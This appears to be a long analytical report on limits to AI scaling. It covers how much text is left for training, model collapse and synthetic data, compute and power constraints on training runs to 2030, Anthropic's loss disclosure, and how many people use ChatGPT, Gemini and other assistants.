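When the text is the same, the penalty is slightly more than three times as large for a model three times the size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

They also measured how many passes it took for repeated tokens to be worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. It took four or five for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Overtraining therefore uses up text faster but also reduces the value lost by repeating it. The main grid of experiments stopped at 361 million parameters, so these numbers may not apply to leading models, which are much larger.

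Changes to training can get more from each pass over the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Stanford researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.2 times as much text to match their best result, even with infinite compute. Running many models together takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that language models that learn by filling in hidden words, instead of always predicting the next one, also get more out of repeated text.

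If a fivefold saving held for trillions of tokens, developers would run out of text nearly two years later. They could also stop adding text and build larger models. The 2024 summary estimates that this would bring gains equal to those from up to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

### Pictures, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images amount to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. They assumed that one image, or one second of video, carries as much useful information as 30 tokens of text. The figure of 30 is a compromise between a low estimate of three tokens and the hundreds that image models typically use.

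The published total for video tokens doesn't match its stated inputs. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to about 280 trillion tokens. YouTube has 7% of internet traffic, so the world total should be about 4,000 trillion, three times the published figure. But 30 tokens a second may be too high. People speak at most four or five tokens a second, so if most of the useful content is speech, the total falls to about 600 trillion.

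A later Epoch AI estimate, which Clancy and Naugle cite, ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens for text, images, audio and video together. The range is wide because people know little about what a model learns from a second of video.

Private text is also plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected a company to train a model on their messages. The data is also split among competing companies, so no single developer could easily get all of it.

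Developers could pay people to write new text, but it would be slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people could write 70 trillion words in a year if they typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Blocked websites and licences

The stock estimate includes pages whether or not developers are allowed to use them. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, or can block them, and the site can still appear in Google's index. Widespread blocking would therefore make the usable stock smaller than 300 trillion tokens.

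Blocking would have a modest effect on the date. If training datasets grow 2.4× a year, developers would run out four months sooner after losing a quarter of the stock, and less than ten months sooner after losing half. Blocking may affect the accuracy of the available text more than the amount. If news organisations block crawlers and content farms don't, the remaining text is less accurate, even if the number of tokens hardly changes.

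Blocking also can't remove copies a developer already has. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues expect developers that collected web text before AI writing became common to have a lasting advantage. New restrictions would add to that advantage, because a newcomer could not collect the same pages.

Licences can restore access to publishers' archives, but they add little text. In the 2022 forecast, books, papers and other curated text came to roughly 5 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the largest published training set. The reasons to pay for this text are that it is accurate and that paying is fair to the people who wrote it.

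### What happens when models learn from models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any published training set contains. But a model trained on another model's writing can inherit the other model's mistakes and omissions.

Shumailov and colleagues named the extreme case model collapse. They took a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then used its output as a training set of the same size for the next model, and repeated this for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When models trained on generated text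 instead, perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

They identified three sources of error. A finite sample misses some rare things, a model may be unable to represent the original text exactly, and training may not find the best version the model could represent. Each generation of models passes its errors on to the next.

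The first source alone can cause collapse. Suppose one web page in a million mentions some fact, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly. If the next model trains on a million pages written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. Later generations cannot recover a lost fact, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten generations. A fact on one page in a hundred is almost certain to survive that long, so rare facts disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues call this early collapse. In late collapse, the output loses most of its variety and hardly resembles the original text.

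Their experiment was unusually harsh. They generated text with a search procedure that favours probable continuations, which removes rare wording faster than random sampling would. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

### Adding to human text or replacing it

When models write new web pages, the existing ones remain. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two ways of training successive generations of language models. They either replaced all earlier text with the latest generation's output or added that output to the original text and all earlier output. The models had between 9 million and 125 million parameters and trained on short children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when they replaced the text, but it stayed level or fell when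 they added to it.

They also proved a version of this for simple linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first generation has one unit of error, the totals grow like this:

| Generations | Replace all data | Replace, but with a larger set each time | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

When all the data stay in the training set, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² units, so the total never exceeds 1.65. In the middle column, generation *i* adds 1/*i*, so the total grows slowly but without limit. Human text prevents runaway growth because a fact that one model loses is still in the training data for the next.

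This is good evidence against the claim that models must become useless, but weaker evidence against the worry that they will lose rare facts. Average loss hardly changes if a model forgets something that appears on one page in a million. In the same paper, image models still got slowly worse even when all their data was kept for training. The faces they generated varied by gender but seemed to lose smaller details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so it had no human text to preserve.

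Some of the dispute is over definitions. *Position* (2025) points out that researchers define collapse so differently that the same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises earlier results as showing that keeping all the data can prevent runaway error but still produce a worse model than training on human text alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that keeping all the data only delays collapse, so each generation may need fresh human data.

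Recent theory is more precise about when models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model that trains only on another model's output can avoid collapse if that model has a stable source of data. Collapse can occur when a chain of models leads back to one without such a source.

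### Rewriting and checking

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test. Researchers at Meta and partner institutions trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had reworded, and "textbooks" it had written from outlines or keywords.

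| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Reworded pages only | No faster |
| One-third reworded pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |

Having a model reword human-written pages worked better than having it write new text from scratch, probably because a reworded page keeps most of the information its human author put into it. Training data with about 30% reworded text usually worked best, and larger models could be trained on less synthetic text than smaller ones before their performance suffered. A more capable model didn't necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters.

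These results are hard to reconcile with a theoretical finding, described in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The theory concerns how much models gain as training data keeps growing, so the harm might appear only in runs much larger than Kang's. Kang and colleagues also tested only a single round of training on synthetic text, and saw patterns resembling collapse in the textbook mixtures. But in their best runs, a third of the training text was synthetic, over 300 times the theoretical threshold, and it helped. *SynthSentry* (2026) tested whether removing suspected machine-written text would restore a model's accuracy, but found that the text had caused no loss of accuracy.

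Developers have largely settled on rewording existing text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes research organisations using substantial compute to build ever larger collections of reworded text, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mixes reworded pages with the originals to avoid model collapse.

Reinforcement learning avoids inherited mistakes by checking the model's work. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Developers can also check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, so they can create practice problems in those fields without waiting for people to write more.

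That doesn't help with most facts about the world, such as the founding dates in Li's quiz, because a model has to read them or look them up. So when human text runs short, models can keep improving at reasoning while their knowledge of rare facts grows slowly, if at all.

### Rare facts and small languages

Text is already scarce in many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a realistic supply of filtered web text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian is about 100 million tokens, enough for a compute-optimal model of about 7 million parameters. By their formula, repeating that text any number of times could make it at most as useful as 1.6 billion tokens of new text, enough for a model of 80 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-1.

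Developers compensate for the shortage of text in languages such as Basque by training one model on many languages, so that it can apply what it learned from English to Basque. They can also have a model translate English text into Basque. Both approaches improve fluency, but neither adds information about subjects that only Basque speakers have written about, such as local history or politics.

Estimates of English's share of the web vary widely. About 45% of the pages in the Common Crawl archive are in English, but only 20% of web content is, according to a survey that Villalobos and colleagues cite. If the survey is closer to the truth, the archive misses much non-English text, and collecting it would add facts as well as tokens.

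A similar problem affects rare facts in major languages. A filter that keeps only 10% to 40% of the web is likely to discard some pages that hold the only record of a fact. Repeating the remaining pages gives a model more chances to learn what they contain but can't restore what the filter removed. A model used to reword those pages may also drop a rare detail or replace it with a more common one.

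*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists worse performance on rare entities among the early signs of collapse. A developer that tracks only average scores could miss this decline. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare events often concern marginalised groups, so models would first lose information about the people who are least written about.

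## How much larger could training runs be by 2030?

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the years since 2020, it will be more than a thousand times that size by the start of 2030. Limited supplies of chips, power and text all make that pace hard to sustain. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models used less compute than outsiders had assumed, so that estimate is now in some doubt.

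### Two growth rates that can't both last

Training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI. Developers used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Costs grew 3.5× a year, more slowly than compute, mostly because each dollar bought more computing power. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year.

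The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. If training runs grow 5× a year while this supply grows 2.5×, a run's share of the supply doubles every year. That share cannot exceed 100%, so eventually chip production must grow faster or training runs must grow more slowly.

However, the starting share is small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running at the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^29 operations in a year. Grok 4's training would have used 0.25% of that. If that share doubled every year, it would take more than eight years to reach 100%.

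A developer reaches its limit much sooner, because it can't use all its chips for one training run. Training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of the power that AI uses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start at 20% and their computing power grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

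The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, but if sales grow only 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will fall towards 2.5×. The two companies would then reach the limit of the world's chip supply sooner. For them to keep growing 4× a year after that, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. This spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and three doublings would take it to $8 trillion.

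### Power, chips, data and delay

In 2024, when it put the growth of training compute at 4× a year, Epoch AI examined whether that pace could last until 2030. It looked at four possible limits and estimated the largest training run each would allow:

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
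| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concludes that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's likely training compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Feasible here means that the chips and electricity could exist, not that anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

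Power is likely to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. US data centres together drew about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024. In a later study with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

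A company could get that much power by spreading a run across several sites. Training suits this fairly well, because the sites need to exchange results only after each batch of text. Building more power stations is also affordable compared with buying the chips. The grid causes the delays, since new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to complete.

The chip supply has kept up well with the 2024 projections. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million for the run to be possible. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

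By the end of 2029, however, the same growth would bring the total to about 870 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million. Epoch AI reports that chips have become 28% more efficient each year on average over the long run. Even if that continues, 870 million H100-equivalents would need around 360 gigawatts. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. The chips would be spread across many countries, but utilities still seem unlikely to connect that much in four years. Growth in chip sales will therefore probably slow before 2030 too.

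Communication delay is the least pressing limit. A model must finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and its layers must process each batch in order. When many chips exchange results, each layer adds a delay of about 400 millionths of a second per batch. A model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, would therefore need at least 0.04 seconds per batch. Given unlimited chips and batches of 60 million tokens, it could train on 33 trillion tokens in under six hours. Real runs last months because the chips need that long to do the arithmetic, so delay matters only for vastly larger models.

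In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue until 2030. It gave three main reasons why it might not: a change in how investors or governments treat AI, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could also speed growth up. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, an increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

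Developers may also slow down by choice. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 5× a year, six weeks of growth is about 20%. A longer pause, or one that several companies joined, would have a larger effect.

### How many models will pass 10^26 FLOP?

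Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and state laws in California and New York use 10^26. As training runs grow, more models pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first model in its data to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025.

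| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The median scenario extends past trends, with compute for the largest run growing 4.6× a year and the number of notable models released each year growing by 18%. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending. Even then, the number of models above the compute threshold rises sixfold in three years, because many developers will be able to exceed it by 2030, while only the largest runs do today.

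The projection counts training runs rather than products. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model, for instance, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The projection also leaves out models that companies never announce.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The count for 2027 now looks too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's loss figures since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree limits based on the loss a model reaches in pre-training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and other reports of the post, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26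 FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the post, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the missing compute isn't simply in a later stage of training. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

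"Most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training compute, thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may have exceeded it. Nesov had guessed earlier in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that Mythos 5 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and that the largest model of 2028 would use 2 × 10^28 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov cut the estimate for Anthropic's next, larger model from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

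The disclosure doesn't refute the 5× trend, which Epoch AI fits to the five models with the most training compute at their release. Grok 4 could be on that trend even if every Claude model were below it. But Epoch AI had already warned in May 2026 that it had little data on closed models after early 2025. If its estimates for other companies' recent models are also too high, the true growth rate is lower.

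At 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a fiftieth of that. The largest training run is therefore a poor guide to what the best model needs, and projections to 2030 vary enormously with the starting point:

| Starting point | At 2.5× a year, by the start of 2030 | At 5× a year |
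|---|---|---|
| Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 | 3 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^29 |
| A Claude model with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

The highest figure is about 440 times the lowest. The run Epoch AI considers feasible, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, lies between the two figures in the first row and is far above both figures in the second row.

Anthropic could have afforded larger runs. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100 at 40% of peak speed, or roughly $200 million at $3 an hour. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a run of that size would have used about 2% of the quarter's spending. The company presumably had better uses for the rest, such as serving users and testing new methods. Its spending on compute is growing 4× a year, but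 its training runs need not grow at the same rate.

### Getting more from the same compute

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than extra compute. "Better algorithms" here means any changes to a model's design, data or training method that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP one year later and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later.

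Researchers often combine growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency into "effective compute", the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 6×, effective compute grows 30× a year. A developer that never increased the size of its runs would still gain 6× a year. An earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, put efficiency growth at only 2.8× a year. Over four years, efficiency gains alone would multiply effective compute by about 60 at the lower rate and about 1,300 at the higher one, so uncertainty about algorithms affects the forecast roughly as much as uncertainty about chips.

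Anthropic's loss figures are consistent with rapid gains. 机器之心 reports that the loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 (the company's strongest released model), and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so these figures can't be compared with those in the scaling-law papers. Larger runs may also explain part of the drop.

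In the same report, Kaplan suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A training run's FLOP count excludes the thousands of smaller runs that led to its design.

Some gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Tian and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind. If many improvements work like this, part of the measured progress in algorithms came from developers training larger models, and progress would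 slow if training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small when companies measure progress every few months at the scale they are using.

### Do the returns justify the cost?

Larger runs also improve a model less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla formula that gives the lowest achievable loss for a training budget of C FLOP:

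**L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155**

The second term is the loss that more compute could still remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 30%:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Reduction from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 0.021 |
| 10^29 | 0.034 | 0.015 |

Going from 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP costs ten times as much as going from 10^27 to 10^28 and reduces the loss by less.

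The paper then compares a leading developer whose spending grows about 3.6× a year with a "meek" one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8× a year. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove while the meek developer is still improving quickly. With the weaker exponent from Kaplan's 2020 laws, the gap peaks after about ten years.

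The conclusion holds for loss, but a small difference in loss can matter a lot. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step does. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, and one that does so 99.5% of the time completes 61%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers. In their data on real models, performance has been converging on the leaders' among models at a similar price per token, but the gap seems constant or growing among models of a fixed size.

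Reinforcement learning is a larger problem for the argument. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their model may not apply when a system learns from its own attempts rather than from human text. In that case, the returns to compute could diminish much more slowly than the table implies, at least in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the answers.

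Factual knowledge depends more on human text. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that returns diminish because larger models master rarer and narrower abilities. If so, a small improvement in average loss may include learning many facts that each appear on only a few web pages. A company whose users mostly ask common questions may not think these facts are worth ten times the cost.

### Model size and text in 2030

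How much text a larger run needs depends on how the developer divides the extra compute. The simplest assumption is the compute-optimal one from Hoffmann and colleagues, in which model size and training text each grow with the square root of compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its 33 trillion tokens, is a convenient starting point because DeepSeek has published all the figures. Four years of growth from April 2026 would give a model like this:

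| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | At 2.5× a year, 2030 | At 5× a year, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^27 |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 206 trillion | 825 trillion |
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 306 billion | 1.2 trillion |

At 5× a year, compute grows 625-fold in four years, so model size and training text each grow 25-fold. At 2.5× a year, compute grows 39-fold over the same period, and model size and training text each grow 6.25-fold.

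The usable stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, counting repeated use. The slower path would use about two-thirds of that by 2030 and all of it in early 2031. The faster path would use it all around the start of 2029 and need almost three times the stock by 2030. Its training compute in 2030 would still be only about a thirtieth of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible.

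On the faster path, a developer could repeat its text more often. The stock contains only about 100 trillion distinct tokens. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 11 passes over them would be worth slightly more than 825 trillion fresh tokens, though overfitting would reduce their value. Reworded text would also help, but if it made up a third of the corpus, the share that worked well for Kang and colleagues, the developer would still need 550 trillion tokens of human text.

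Alternatively, the developer could stop at 300 trillion tokens and spend the rest of the compute on a larger model. Active parameters would then grow 69 times instead of 25, to about 3.4 trillion, and total parameters to about 110 trillion. The model would train on about 89 tokens per active parameter, compared with 670 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tian and colleagues' formulas imply that the best ratio is roughly 65, so the shortage of text need not waste training compute. But each token served would take 69 times as much computation as it does with V4-Pro, so a company with hundreds of millions of users would have a strong reason to distil the model into smaller ones. These would probably lose some of the rare facts that the large model could store.

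Developers that follow Anthropic's approach may not face this choice by 2030. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Even at V4-Pro's much higher ratio, it needs about 106 trillion, roughly a third of the usable stock.

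## How many people use AI systems, and how many might by 2030?

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, twelve times as many as in November 2023. Google and Meta each report a billion monthly users for their assistants. Nobody outside the companies knows how many different people these figures represent, though the total is probably well over a billion. Forecasts for 2030 are even less certain. If ChatGPT kept growing as it has recently, it would have between 3 billion and 114 billion weekly users at the end of that year, depending on which recent period's growth is extended. The world will have about 8.6 billion people by then.

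Growth in users doesn't have to follow growth in training runs. A company can train one model and serve it to ten million people or a billion, as long as it has enough chips for inference.

### ChatGPT since 2023

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 33 million |
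| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 25 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 17 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |

OpenAI chose to announce these round numbers, so each could have been several weeks out of date when it appeared. Other figures fit between them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 350 million weekly users in late November 2024, based on OpenAI's internal records. dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for that August.

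The monthly gains rose until October 2025, fell for most of a year and then jumped. OpenAI first reported 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference in late September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, as saying in early November that ChatGPT had gained its last 200 million users in two months, at about 100 million every 30 days. Since OpenAI already had 1.2 billion users in September, most of that growth must have happened in August and September.

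The published figure has hardly changed since. In early December OpenAI still reported "more than 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Growth of 100 million a month would have brought it to about 1.4 billion by then. Either growth has slowed again or OpenAI is waiting to reach a rounder number before it updates the figure.

Such a sudden jump could also come from a change in what OpenAI counts. The company described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include products other than ChatGPT. But IT之家 reports that two such products, ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex, together had just over 35 million weekly users. Even if none of these people also used ordinary ChatGPT, they would explain less than a fifth of the jump.

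### Gemini, Meta AI, Claude and Grok

| Assistant | Users | Counted per | Date | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | week | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini | 1 billion | month | October 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | month | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | month | May 2026 | outside estimate |
| Grok | 117 million | month | March 2026 | SpaceX filing |

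Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Gemini's billion users in late October, as reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That count is monthly and rose by 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The last three rows come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Meta has not updated its total since May 2025. Anthropic has never published one, so the Claude figure is an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Another firm, Similarweb, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later.

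The table has a large gap because it leaves out Chinese assistants. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where people use ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and others instead. Most of their users would therefore not already be counted in the table.

ChatGPT has lost some of its early lead. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reports these estimates of app market share from the tracking firm Apptopia:

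| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% | −23.8 points |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% | +10.5 points |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% | +13.6 points |

ChatGPT's share fell by a third while its weekly users more than doubled, because the market grew faster than ChatGPT. Grok gained even more of the lost share than Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' own counts. By Apptopia's shares, Grok was 60% as large as Gemini in January 2026. But Google reported 750 million monthly Gemini users in early February, and SpaceX's filing lists 117 million for Grok in March, only 16% as many. Apptopia must be measuring something narrower than monthly users worldwide, so its figures are better evidence that ChatGPT's lead shrank than of how much it shrank.

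The shift may also have slowed. Gemini's monthly users rose 54%, from 650 million in autumn 2025 to a billion in autumn 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose 50% over roughly the same year.

### Why the counts don't add up to people

The figures in the table of assistants add up to about 3.6 billion, more than two-fifths of the world's population, but that total has no clear meaning.

The first row counts people who used the product in a week, and the other rows count people who used it in a month. If everyone opens an app every week, the two counts are equal. If each person opens it only once a month, with use spread evenly across the weeks, the monthly count is about 4.3 times the weekly count, because a month has about 4.3 weeks. An app with a billion monthly users could therefore have anywhere from about 230 million to a billion weekly users. Gemini may have nearly as many weekly users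 as ChatGPT or less than a fifth as many.

Headlines often blur this difference. Three reports of a billion users in the summer of 2026 each used a different measure. In June, ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users by Sensor Tower's estimate, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). On 31 July, OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users" but did not say whether the figure was weekly. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that it covered all of the company's products. OpenAI first reported more than a billion weekly active users on 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

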